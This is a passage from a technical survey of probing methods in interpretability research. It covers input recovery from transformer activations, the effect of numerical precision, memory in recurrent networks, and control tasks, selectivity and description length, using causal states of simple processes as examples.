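Random pairs of texts are a mild test because they usually differ in most of their words. In a harder test, the researchers took the ten texts with the closest vectors and extended each with every item in the vocabulary. For Gemma3-1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were usually nearly identical pieces of code, one with a few extra line breaks at the end. Such inputs differ only in the length of a run of one repeated symbol, which is also what distinguishes state A from state B in the Even process.

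### Recovering the input with SIPIT

If the vectors identify the input, an algorithm should be able to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues present such an algorithm, SIPIT, which needs the network's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. The vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ symbols, so after recovering the first $t-1$, SIPIT can try each possible next symbol, run the network, and keep the symbol whose vector matches. An input of $T$ symbols from a vocabulary $V$ takes at most $T|V|$ trials, compared with $|V|^T$ for a search over whole inputs. The Even process has two symbols, so an input of length ten takes at most 20 trials.

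SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small on 100 inputs of 20 tokens each (tokens are words or word fragments). It took 28 seconds per input on average when it used gradients to decide which candidates to try first, and about 3,890 seconds when it tried them in random order. It still succeeds with noisy vectors if the error in each is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' vectors.

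SIPIT followed by the function $\epsilon$ identifies the causal state perfectly without training a probe. The network stores the past, SIPIT recovers it, and the researcher's own program computes the parity. A probe, by contrast, usually receives only the vector at one position and cannot run the network. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone determines the input, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to recover the input from that vector.

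### Numerical precision

Two different vectors can be too close to tell apart in practice. For a finite set of inputs, the margin $m$ is the smallest distance between any two of their vectors. Von Strauss proves that an encoding stays injective under every disturbance that moves each vector by less than $m/2$, and that no larger bound works. Vectors at least $m$ apart can't meet if each moves less than $m/2$, but the closest two can meet at their midpoint if each moves exactly $m/2$.

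Rounding is such a disturbance. If a vector has $d$ entries and we round each to a grid with spacing $\delta$, the vector moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Rounding therefore preserves injectivity when $\delta < m/\sqrt{d}$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where $d = 4096$, this guarantee requires a spacing below 1/64 of the margin. When von Strauss rounded this model's activations for a large collection of texts, no two texts merged at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 pairs merged at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

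Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights of three models to 4 bits. The smallest distance between last-layer activations even increased, from 1.27 to 2.28 in Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding the activations could still cause collisions because it limits how many different vectors there are, whereas rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations still vary finely.

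Ordinary numerical precision also limits that number. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per position, so at 16 bits each there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible vectors. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or almost 17 bits per token. Beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible inputs than vectors, so some inputs must share a vector. This limit does not apply to the theorem because it concerns real numbers, which have unlimited digits.

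Collisions can appear much earlier for particular inputs. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare an input with the same input with its last symbol repeated once more. They prove that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the input grows, if positional information fades with distance. They also asked Google's large language model Gemini 1.5 for the last symbol of a sequence of 1s ending in a 0. The model began to answer 1, incorrectly, when the sequence reached about 300 symbols.

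Rounding can erase the difference between two causal states, even in a single attention head. Suppose the head gives every position equal weight and outputs the proportion of 1s. For a 0 followed by $k$ 1s, the output is $k/(k+1)$. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which numbers between 1/2 and 1 are multiples of 1/256. The outputs for $k = 18$ and $k = 19$ are 0.9474 and 0.9500, and both round to 243/256, although the first past is in state A and the second is in state B. If the rest of the vector doesn't record the length of the run, no probe can tell them apart, however flexible it is.

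### Recurrent networks and fading memory

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single state vector, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. It has no access to the earlier symbols except through this vector. If the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a factor $c < 1$, then two pasts that end in the same $k$ symbols satisfy

$$\lVert h_t - h'_t \rVert \leq c^k \lVert h_{t-k} - h'_{t-k} \rVert.$$

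*Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) derives this kind of exponential forgetting for echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights are random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. Forgetting is also common at the start of ordinary training. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiňo, 2003) proves that small weights and a squashing activation function make the update a contraction. Such a network behaves like a definite memory machine, whose response depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols.

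The binary fraction for the Even process is a contraction with $c = 1/2$, since each new symbol $x$ changes the fraction from $a$ to $x/2 + a/2$. In exact arithmetic it preserves the whole past. With eight binary digits, it preserves only the last eight symbols. All pasts that end in eight or more 1s then share one value, and they make up 1/16 of all pasts. Two-thirds of them are in state A, so an ideal probe answers A for all of them and is wrong on 1/48 of all pasts, which still gives it an accuracy of 97.9%. High average accuracy over ordinary pasts can therefore hide a complete loss of the state on long runs of 1s.

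Trained networks may remember even less than their precision allows. *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance* (2022) tested classical recurrent networks and two common gated designs, the LSTM and the GRU. It reports a hard limit on how far apart two inputs can be for these networks to relate them, and the limit is far below what information theory permits.

However, recurrent networks do not have to forget. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) notes that contractive echo state networks cannot recognize certain simple languages, but it also constructs a recurrent network that imitates any finite-state machine. Applied to the Even process, this construction would track the parity through a run of any length, merging nearly all pasts while keeping the causal states apart. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss,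 Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) shows that an LSTM with finite precision can also count. A counter that resets at each 0 keeps run lengths of 18 and 19 one unit apart, though a probe would still have to compute the parity of the count.

### Embedding theorems for recurrent networks

The transformer theorem has a partial counterpart for recurrent networks. In *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, Hart, Hook and Dawes (2019) study an echo state network that receives one measurement at a time from a deterministic, reversible system. The system's state moves on a compact surface of dimension $q$, and the network has more than $2q$ units. If the recurrent weights are small enough, the effect of the network's starting state fades, and the network's state converges to a fixed function of the system's state. For typical measurements, this function is a smooth embedding, and therefore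 injective, with positive probability over the random weights. Hart and colleagues conjecture that the probability is one.

A stronger result holds for networks with a linear update. *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega, 2021) shows that randomly generated linear systems produce an embedding, and that Takens's classical theorem on reconstructing a system from successive measurements is a special case. For echo state networks, the tutorial review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) still presents the weaker result, that an embedding occurs with positive probability.

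These theorems don't extend to random symbol sequences. In a deterministic, reversible system, the present state fixes the entire past, so a network that stores $q$ numbers stores the entire past. The Even process generates new randomness at every step, on average 2/3 of a bit per symbol, so a past of $n$ symbols takes about $2n/3$ bits to store. A recurrent network with 64 units of 16 bits each has 1,024 bits, so after roughly 1,500 symbols it must start representing different typical pasts with the same hidden state. The causal state takes less than one bit, and a network could keep it indefinitely.

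### Injective layers with unreadable states

The margin $m$ is not quite the right measure for decoding causal states, because it includes pairs of pasts that a probe has no need to separate. A more relevant quantity is the smallest distance between pasts in different states:

$$m_\epsilon = \min_{\epsilon(x) \neq \epsilon(x')} \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert.$$

An encoding that stores only the parity has $m = 0$ and $m_\epsilon = 1$, so it fails every collision test even though its causal states are easy to read. An encoding that stores ten-symbol pasts as binary fractions passes the collision test with $m = 1/1024$, but its $m_\epsilon$ is also $1/1024$.

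An injective layer can also encode the state so much more weakly than another signal that noise obscures the state. For example, a layer could output two numbers, the latest symbol and the binary fraction divided by 1,000. Different pasts would still get different vectors. If rounding or measurement then adds random noise of size 0.01 to each number, a probe can still read the latest symbol but almost nothing of the fraction, so it does little better than the 2/3 accuracy that the latest symbol alone allows. A later layer could multiply the second number by 1,000, but this would also multiply any noise already present.

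Because of this difference between storing and reading, some researchers measure how well a limited decoder can reconstruct the input. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did so for nine image classifiers. For each layer, they took small patches of the layer's own input and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output at that place. Their score, recoverability, is the fraction of the variance in new patches that the decoder reproduces:

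$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}.$$

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer that combines neighbouring pixels to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. Compression predicted the score more consistently than depth did. Layers at any depth scored close to 1 if they had at least as many outputs as there were important directions of variation in the patches. In layers that compressed their input, increasing the decoder's size often kept raising the score, so the scores are lower bounds.

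Spiridonov and colleagues also repeated the measurement with random weights in the layers. Training had usually made the layer's input slightly harder to recover. Across 13 trained networks (the original nine and four trained on smaller images), the average difference in the result between trained and random weights ranged from $-0.103$ to $+0.039$ and was negative in ten.

In a separate experiment, Spiridonov and colleagues used black-and-white patches of nine pixels, which, like short pasts, have few possible values (512 in this case). They treat a noiseless encoder of these patches as injective, so its output determines the patch whatever the weights are. (Strictly, a ReLU layer can send several patches to the same vector of zeros.) All encoders then carry the same information about the patch, so they added noise to the outputs to compare them. With noise, the ranking of encoders by recoverability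 agreed closely with their ranking by information when they used the best possible decoder (rank correlation 0.97), and less closely when they used a linear decoder (0.85).

The study concerns images and single layers, so its numbers do not apply to transformers that read symbols. Its measure also gives most weight to whatever varies most. In two layers of one network, the trained filters carried less information than random ones but allowed a better reconstruction at low noise. Similarly, a layer could score close to 1 even if the decoder missed a faint parity signal, or close to 0 even if the parity was easy to decode.

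### From an existing decoder to a learned one

Even if the distances are large enough and the probe family contains a good decoder, training still has to find that decoder from a limited number of examples. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, shows how large the gap can be between the existence of a decoder and what training finds. Models almost always give different vectors to the different texts in a finite dataset, so an inverse exists. Badger froze a small transformer that had learned to predict the next token and trained a decoder, usually as large as the transformer, to reconstruct 512 tokens from the last vector. On new texts, the decoder identified 5.0% of the tokens, compared with 4.7% when the transformer was untrained.

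The method works better when the information is easy to use. Badger applied it to a transformer trained to pack its input into one vector, and the new decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens, compared with 43.3% for the decoder trained alongside that transformer. The method also works better on short texts. With a version of Llama that has about a billion weights, the decoder recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5% in 512-token texts.

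SIPIT's perfect recovery is consistent with these results because SIPIT uses the vectors at all positions and can run the network. Badger's experiment does not show whether the decoder failed because the distances were too small or because the function was too hard to learn. Decoding a causal state is also easier than reconstructing the text, because the probe needs only enough information about the past to identify the state.

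The number of possible pasts grows so quickly with length that a probe can't rely on memorizing its examples. If the 59,049 Mess3 pasts of ten symbols were equally likely, a random sample of 59,049 pasts would still miss about 37% of them. At twenty symbols, there are almost 3.5 billion possible pasts. The Even process forbids many sequences but still allows more than 433 million pasts of forty symbols. The probe therefore has to generalize to vectors it has never seen.

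Whether a probe can generalize to new pasts depends on how the encoding arranges them. Mess3 is a favorable case because older symbols have less effect on the belief. If the encoding puts pasts with the same recent symbols close together, nearby vectors have similar beliefs, and a probe can interpolate between its examples.

The binary fraction of the Even process is much less favorable. The ten-symbol pasts 1111111110 and 0000000001 differ in every symbol, and the first leads to state A while the second leads to B. If the newest symbol is the first binary digit, their fractions are 511/1024 and 512/1024. A probe that outputs 0 for A and 1 for B must rise by 1 over a distance of 1/1024, so its slope must reach at least 1,024. For forty-symbol pasts, the slope must exceed a trillion. As the fraction approaches 1, the state keeps alternating between A and B. No continuous function can follow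 all of these alternations, and any finite set of examples covers only the first few.

### What success on new pasts adds

The existence proof establishes that a decoder exists, but it does not require a trained probe to do well on held-out pasts. A probe that does so is a particular decoder, from a stated family, found by a stated training method with a stated amount of data. With 10,000 independently sampled held-out pasts, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with a probability of at least 95%.

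If a probe identifies the Even process's state correctly 99% of the time, at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the state remain, by Fano's inequality, which bounds uncertainty in terms of error rate. The activations must therefore carry at least 0.84 of the state's 0.918 bits, so the network can't have kept only the latest symbol, which carries about 0.25 bits. The probe's accuracy also shows that the distances between vectors were large enough for it to use, and that their arrangement let it generalize from its training examples.

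The test applies only to pasts like those in the sample. The twelve-step probe on the binary fraction scores above 99% on held-out pasts, although it gives the same answer for every run of twelve or more 1s. Only about one past in a thousand ends in twenty or more 1s, so an ordinary sample barely tests such runs. Testing them separately would reveal this probe's errors. But a counting network would pass at every length if its probe could compute whether any whole number is even or odd, and the probe would still be doing the parity calculation.

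A probe can also succeed on new pasts when the network has learned nothing. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that activations in untrained recurrent networks with small random weights already formed clusters. The clusters matched Markov prediction contexts, which group pasts by their most recent symbols. If a process's causal states depend on only a few recent symbols, a probe could read the states from these clusters and generalize well to new pasts.

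## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe can memorize or compute on its own. A control task estimates this contribution by training the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict random labels, which the network cannot have computed. Hewitt and Liang designed the method for words and grammar. Applying it to causal states takes some care because long pasts do not recur the way words do.

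### A fixed random label for each word

In a part-of-speech task, every word in a sentence has a label such as noun, verb or adjective. The right label can depend on the sentence, since "run" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang draw one label at random for each word in the vocabulary and attach it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. "Run" might always count as a preposition. If $C(v)$ is the label drawn for word $v$, the control task gives the sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the labels

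$$C(x_1), C(x_2), \dots, C(x_T).$$

The labels are drawn independently, so one word's label doesn't help predict another's. Their frequencies roughly match those of the real parts of speech, so guessing the most common label works about equally well on the control task and the real one. To do better than guessing, a probe has to identify the word from its activation vector and look up a label that it memorized in training. Since each word keeps its label, the memorized labels also apply in new sentences. The probe's accuracy can reach the share of held-out words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest.

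Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

### The part-of-speech study on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested the idea on ELMo, a 2018 language model made of recurrent networks that read in both directions. They trained probes on vectors from its first recurrent layer, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with 45 parts of speech. The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate on the real task, but their accuracy differed more on the control task.

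| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and 21.6 points on random labels, so the probe used nearly all of its extra flexibility to memorize each word's label, which the linear probe also did to a considerable extent.

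Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for every word. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it too, but only at settings Hewitt and Liang had to search for. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. Stopping training early had little effect on this task.

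They ran a second study on grammatical structure, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on. The control task attached all occurrences of a given word in the same way, either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on grammar and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Strong weight decay raised selectivity to 6.2 but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Early stopping did improve selectivity in this study, whereas training on fewer sentences greatly reduced accuracy.

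Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of the two part-of-speech probes. The probe with a hidden layer often mistook a proper noun ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, for a plural, while the linear probe rarely did. They suspect that the more flexible probe read "proper noun" and "plural" as separate features and combined them into a label. This would be a small linguistic example of the concern about parity, where the probe computes something from features that the network supplies.

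### Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently

Part-of-speech probes are slightly more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second, as several earlier studies had also found. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0.

Hewitt and Liang attribute the reversal to how easily a probe can identify words from each layer. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily recover the word's identity, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. On the second layer, the probe has less access to that clue and must rely more on information the network has computed from context. They found support for this in an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's own word vectors, where the linear probe reached 96.3, nearly as high as on the second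 layer, but with a selectivity of only 20.6.

From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 points on the control. The whole gain in selectivity therefore came from words becoming harder to identify. This supports Hewitt and Liang's account if word identity is the only shortcut available to the probe, but the accuracies would be the same if the second layer had only made words harder to identify and added no grammatical information.

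### Coin-flip labels on pasts

For causal states, the closest equivalent of a word is less obvious. The latest symbol has only two values in the Even process, so a probe can easily memorize a label for each. If labels are assigned to complete pasts instead, every probe scores at chance on new pasts, so subtracting the control accuracy does not measure memorization.

A workable compromise is to give one random label to each possible ending of a fixed length, as in the earlier example with eight symbols. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) do something similar with words in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. When they probe for a property of two or three successive words, they give each pair or triple its own random label.

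A past from the Even process can end in 231 different ten-symbol sequences, excluding the all-1s sequence, which does not determine the causal state. The rarest of these endings has a probability of 1/1536, so a sample of 10,000 pasts should contain each about six times or more. Suppose the network stores each ending as a binary fraction, newest symbol first.

An ending can have from zero to nine 1s after its last 0. The ten possible counts give ten intervals that alternate between states A and B, so nine cuts separate the states perfectly. With coin-flip labels, an average of half the 230 boundaries between neighbouring endings need a cut, or 115 cuts, with a standard deviation of 7.6.

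A probe's size can change its selectivity even when the encoding stays the same. Suppose each hidden unit is a step function that makes one cut. With 230 units, a probe can reproduce any labelling, so it scores 100% on both the causal states and the coin flips, and its selectivity is zero. With nine units, it still scores 100% on the causal states but can produce only about $2^{53}$ of the $2^{231}$ possible labellings. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average of independent random variables strays far from its expected value, then implies that for more than 99% of coin-flip labellings, no nine-unit probe gets over 80% of the endings right. For those labellings, selectivity is at least 20 points.

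High selectivity against coin-flip labels therefore shows that the probe didn't memorize endings one by one, but the probe may still have computed the state itself, as the nine-unit probe does. Description length includes the probe's own complexity, so it would reflect the gap between 9 and 115 units without anyone having to choose a probe size first.

The example also shows that the simplest probe need not be the most selective. On this encoding a linear probe can't do better than always answering A, so its accuracy can't fall much on the control. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) reports a real case of this. Its probes estimated the probability that a stretch of a sentence forms a grammatical unit, and the control gave each pair of words a random number between 0 and 1. A probe with 16 hidden units did better than a linear probe on the control, but it led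 by more on the real task, so it was more selective.

### Labels from a random automaton

Control labels assigned by coin flips have no pattern, whereas causal states follow a fixed rule that determines the next state after each symbol. The comparison is fairer if the control labels follow the same kind of rule. A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. In the Even process's table, a 0 leads to A from either state, and a 1 swaps A and B. A researcher can fill in a table at random, run the automaton over the same pasts, and use its final state as the control label.

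If a probe decodes the causal states well and the states of comparable automata badly, the encoding favours the causal states over other quantities that require similar tracking of the symbols. That would rule out the explanation that the probe can decode any simple function of the symbols equally well.

With two states and two symbols there are 16 transition tables, because each symbol can leave the state alone, swap it, or set it to either of two values. Here is how many cuts each table needs on the binary fraction if every automaton starts in the same state and reads the ten-symbol ending.

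| What the final state records | Number of tables | Cuts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every ending has the same label) | 7 | 0 |
| Whether the latest symbol, or any symbol, is a 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Parity of the 1s since the last 0 (the causal state) | 2 | 9 |
| Parity of the 0s since the last 1 | 2 | 9 or 10 |
| Parity of all the 1s in the ending | 2 | 175 |

The parity of the 0s since the last 1 doesn't help predict the Even process, but a probe can read it from the binary fraction about as easily as it can read the causal state. The probe is therefore not selective for the causal state under this control, which is the correct result for a network that has computed neither. If the network also stores the causal state as a parity bit, a single threshold reads the causal state without error but can't do the same for the parity of the 0s. The automaton control thus distinguishes the two encodings.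 If coin flips were the only control, a probe with nine units would look selective on both.

The table also shows that results vary widely between random automata, so a comparison with only one is weak evidence. Ten of the 16 automata are trivial or nearly so, and two need more cuts than the average coin-flip labelling, because neighbouring endings on the line usually differ in the parity of their 1s. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating such comparisons as hypothesis tests, where the real score has to stand out from a distribution of scores obtained under randomization. For automata, that means drawing many at random and discarding the trivial ones.

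The labels should be about equally easy to guess as well. Over long pasts of the Even process, the parity of the 0s has its more common value 7/9 of the time, compared with 2/3 for the causal state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for such differences with a score called recovery,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - m}{1 - m},$$

where $m$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe that has learned nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

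Allchin's experiments suggest that the control automata should also match the process's own automaton in whether they are permutation automata, in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. He trained agents by trial and error to steer hidden automata towards a rewarded state, then probed the agents' activations for the automaton's current state. In a test on fresh automata, the probe failed to find the state for 86 of the 103 permutation automata. The automaton that tracks the parity of all the 1s is of this type, since no input ever resets it. The Even process's own automaton is not, because every 0 resets it. If the controls were mostly permutation automata, a probe might decode the causal states better than the control states merely because the causal states' automaton has a reset.

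### Belief states of another process

Random automata make poor controls for Mess3 because its labels are points in a triangle rather than a few discrete states. A researcher can instead compute control labels by running Bayes' rule with the wrong parameters. For example, after the past 01, an observer who thinks the hidden state jumps to each other state with probability 0.05 has the belief (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the observer thinks that probability is 0.15, they give less weight to the older symbol and their belief is (0.21, 0.73, 0.06). Both beliefs are functions of the same past, but only one is correct for the process that generated it.

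This control tests whether the probe has found the beliefs of the particular process or something that many similar processes share, such as a weighted tally of recent symbols. A probe for a similar process's beliefs will still score above zero, because those beliefs resemble the right ones. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* therefore estimates the score this resemblance should produce. For each pair of processes from the same family, it fits a linear map from the true beliefs of one to the beliefs of the other on the same sequence. It then compares that fit with the fit of a linear probe that predicts the other process's beliefs from a language model's activations.

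The two sets of scores were correlated in most layers of all six language models. Activations from one process predicted the beliefs of similar processes well and those of dissimilar processes less well. But the probes decoded the wrong beliefs noticeably better than the correct beliefs alone would allow. The activations must therefore contain information about the past beyond the correct belief, as expected of an encoding that distinguishes different pasts.

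Expected scores matter because a raw ranking can mislead. On the binary fraction, the states of a process that depends only on the last two symbols were easier to decode than those of the Even process, which produced the data.

### Shuffled pairings of pasts and states

The simplest and most common control for belief states is to pair them with activations at random. Shai and colleagues did this for Mess3. The shuffled beliefs still form the same fractal, but they no longer match the pasts that produced the activations. The fitted map then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. Least squares should do this when the inputs don't help predict the targets, because the best constant guess is the average belief, which by symmetry is one third for each state.

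The collapse to the centre shows that a linear map can't produce the desired picture from the residual stream without a real relation between pasts and beliefs. One might have suspected that it could, because a residual stream of 64 numbers offers many directions to project along.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of test to check that a flexible linear map could not fit just any target. It shuffles the beliefs in the training set, refits the probe and scores it on unshuffled test data. Such a check is worthwhile on the training data when models are large. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* fits each probe to 1,000 positions, and one of its models has 4,096 activations per position, so a linear map can reproduce any labels on the training positions if the activation vectors are linearly independent. But a probe trained on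 shuffled labels learns no relationship that holds at new positions, so it is bound to score poorly there whatever the network has learned.

With held-out scoring, then, a shuffled control mainly guards against faults in the experiment, such as test data leaking into training. A probe will score higher than this control on any function of the past that it can learn. That includes labels fixed by a coin flip for each of the 231 endings, on which a large enough probe scores 100% even for new pasts.

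The word "selectivity" is now used for both designs. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, cites Hewitt and Liang but defines selectivity as the gap between a probe's accuracy and its accuracy after training on permuted labels. The two definitions can give very different values. On ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's probe with 1,000 hidden units had a selectivity of 4.5 when each word had a fixed control label. If they had instead permuted the labels across occurrences, the control accuracy would have dropped to roughly the frequency of the most common part of speech, and the same probe would have looked highly selective.

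### Controls matched for position

A shuffled control is more informative if the shuffle leaves a suspected shortcut intact. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activation vectors from a language model's step-by-step solution of a problem into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained a linear probe to predict which vectors would make that run produce the right answer. Vectors from early in the solution succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position in the solution.

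They built two control tasks to test for this possibility. The "origin" control gives every vector at a given position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. This preserves each position's true success rate, so a probe that knows only the position can exploit that rate as fully as before.

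Mehrafarin and Konstas score a probe by the probability that it ranks a random successful vector above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe scored 0.836, compared with 0.615 on the origin control and 0.552 on the within-position control. The real probe beat the within-position control on every task, both in this model and in Qwen 2.5 7B. The smallest margin was 0.042, and in that case the origin control beat the real probe.

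Random-Random-XOR has a similar shortcut. If every sequence began with a new triple, a probe could use position alone to determine whether the next symbol was a first, second or third bit. It would identify the hidden state at the start of each triple and guess between two equally likely states elsewhere, for an accuracy of 2/3. An ordinary shuffle would reduce the control's accuracy to 1/3, so a probe that used only position would appear to decode the state. Shuffling within positions would keep the control's accuracy at 2/3, so a probe could beat it only by distinguishing between pasts of the same length.

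### What the control score measures

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that, because the labels are random, only the probe can learn the control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether the control score stays the same when the probe moves to a different network, as it should if it reflects the probe alone. They compared the language model GPT-2 with a copy whose weights they had randomly reset. Besides a linear and a two-layer probe, they used a method with no separate classifier. It trains a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech.

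| Method | Trained: part of speech | Trained: control | Untrained: part of speech | Untrained: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods on the untrained network, and for prompting it fell almost to zero. The control score therefore also reflects how easily a method can recover word identity from the activations. Selectivity and accuracy on the untrained network lead to different conclusions about prompting. On the trained network, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points. On the untrained network, it barely beats always guessing the most common label, which is right 12.6% of the time, so by that measure it learns the least on its own.

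Because of this dependence, two networks that have both computed the causal state can differ in selectivity. Suppose one network stores only the parity bit of the Even process and another stores the parity bit together with the binary fraction. A probe with 230 hidden units scores 100% on the state in both cases. On coin-flip labels for the 231 endings, it scores little more than 50% with the first network, which produces only two distinct vectors, and 100% with the second. The second network therefore has lower selectivity because it keeps the past, which nearly every transformer does in exact arithmetic. By the data processing argument of Pimentel and colleagues, an injective encoding carries complete information about both sets of labels, so selectivity can only reflect how easily a probe extracts them.

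Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that accuracy on the control task depends on both the probe and the representation, and their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on some layers revealing words more easily than others. Their claim that only the probe can learn the control task holds only in a weaker form. The network can't have computed the random labels, but it can make them easier or harder to memorize. Researchers should therefore publish both the task accuracy and the control accuracy, since the difference alone doesn't show whether a layer gained selectivity because the property became easier to read or because the inputs became harder to tell apart.

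### When structure alone makes a label easy

A second objection would stand even if every network revealed its inputs equally well. Real properties usually have a structure that random labels lack, which makes them easier to decode regardless of what computed the representation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of nesting depth in a sequence of brackets, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can therefore decode the depth from any representation that keeps these two counts, even if no part of the network has combined them.

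The nine cuts for the Even process show the same thing, and they are evidence against a common reading of selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends control tasks as standard practice and takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. The binary fraction does so in the weak sense that the property is in the activations in a learnable form. But the nine-unit probe is a counterexample if the phrase means that the network computed the property.

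One reply is to use controls with comparable structure, as the random automata do. Another is to measure how much selectivity structure produces without training, which Li and colleagues' figures allow for parts of speech. On untrained GPT-2, selectivity was 5.5 points for prompting, 2.2 for the two-layer probe and 3.1 for the linear probe, compared with 19.8, 24.4 and 40.8 after training. Structure alone therefore accounts for little of the selectivity here. It might account for much more in Hewitt and Liang's study, where the linear probe already had 20.6 points of selectivity on the untrained recurrent network and only 26.0 on ELMo's first layer. However, the untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors, so part of the 20.6 points may come from training.

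For causal states, the share may vary as widely between processes. States that depend only on the last two or three symbols would show high selectivity even in the untrained recurrent networks described earlier, because those networks retain recent symbols. But recent symbols alone are not enough to determine the parity of a long run of 1s.

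## Description length as a measure of how readily a state can be read

On the binary fraction of the Even process, a probe with 230 step units scores 100% on both the causal states and coin-flip labels, although the causal states need only nine cuts and the coin flips about 115. Description length captures this difference, which accuracy misses, because it is the number of bits needed to specify the labels, including the bits that specify the probe. The measure comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The principle takes the shortest description of a set of data to be the best explanation of it (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) turned the principle into a method for scoring probes.

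### Sending labels from Alice to Bob

Suppose Alice has the activation vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are $K$ possible labels and she ignores the activations, she can use the uniform code, which spends the same number of bits on every label:

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = n \log_2 K.$$

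If Alice and Bob already share a model that gives each label a probability $p(y \mid a)$, she can do better. There is a code whose total length, to within one bit, is

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid a_i).$$

A label that the model gives probability 1/8 takes three bits to send, one with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1 takes none. The total over all labels is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally minimise, so training a probe is the same task as shortening Alice's message.

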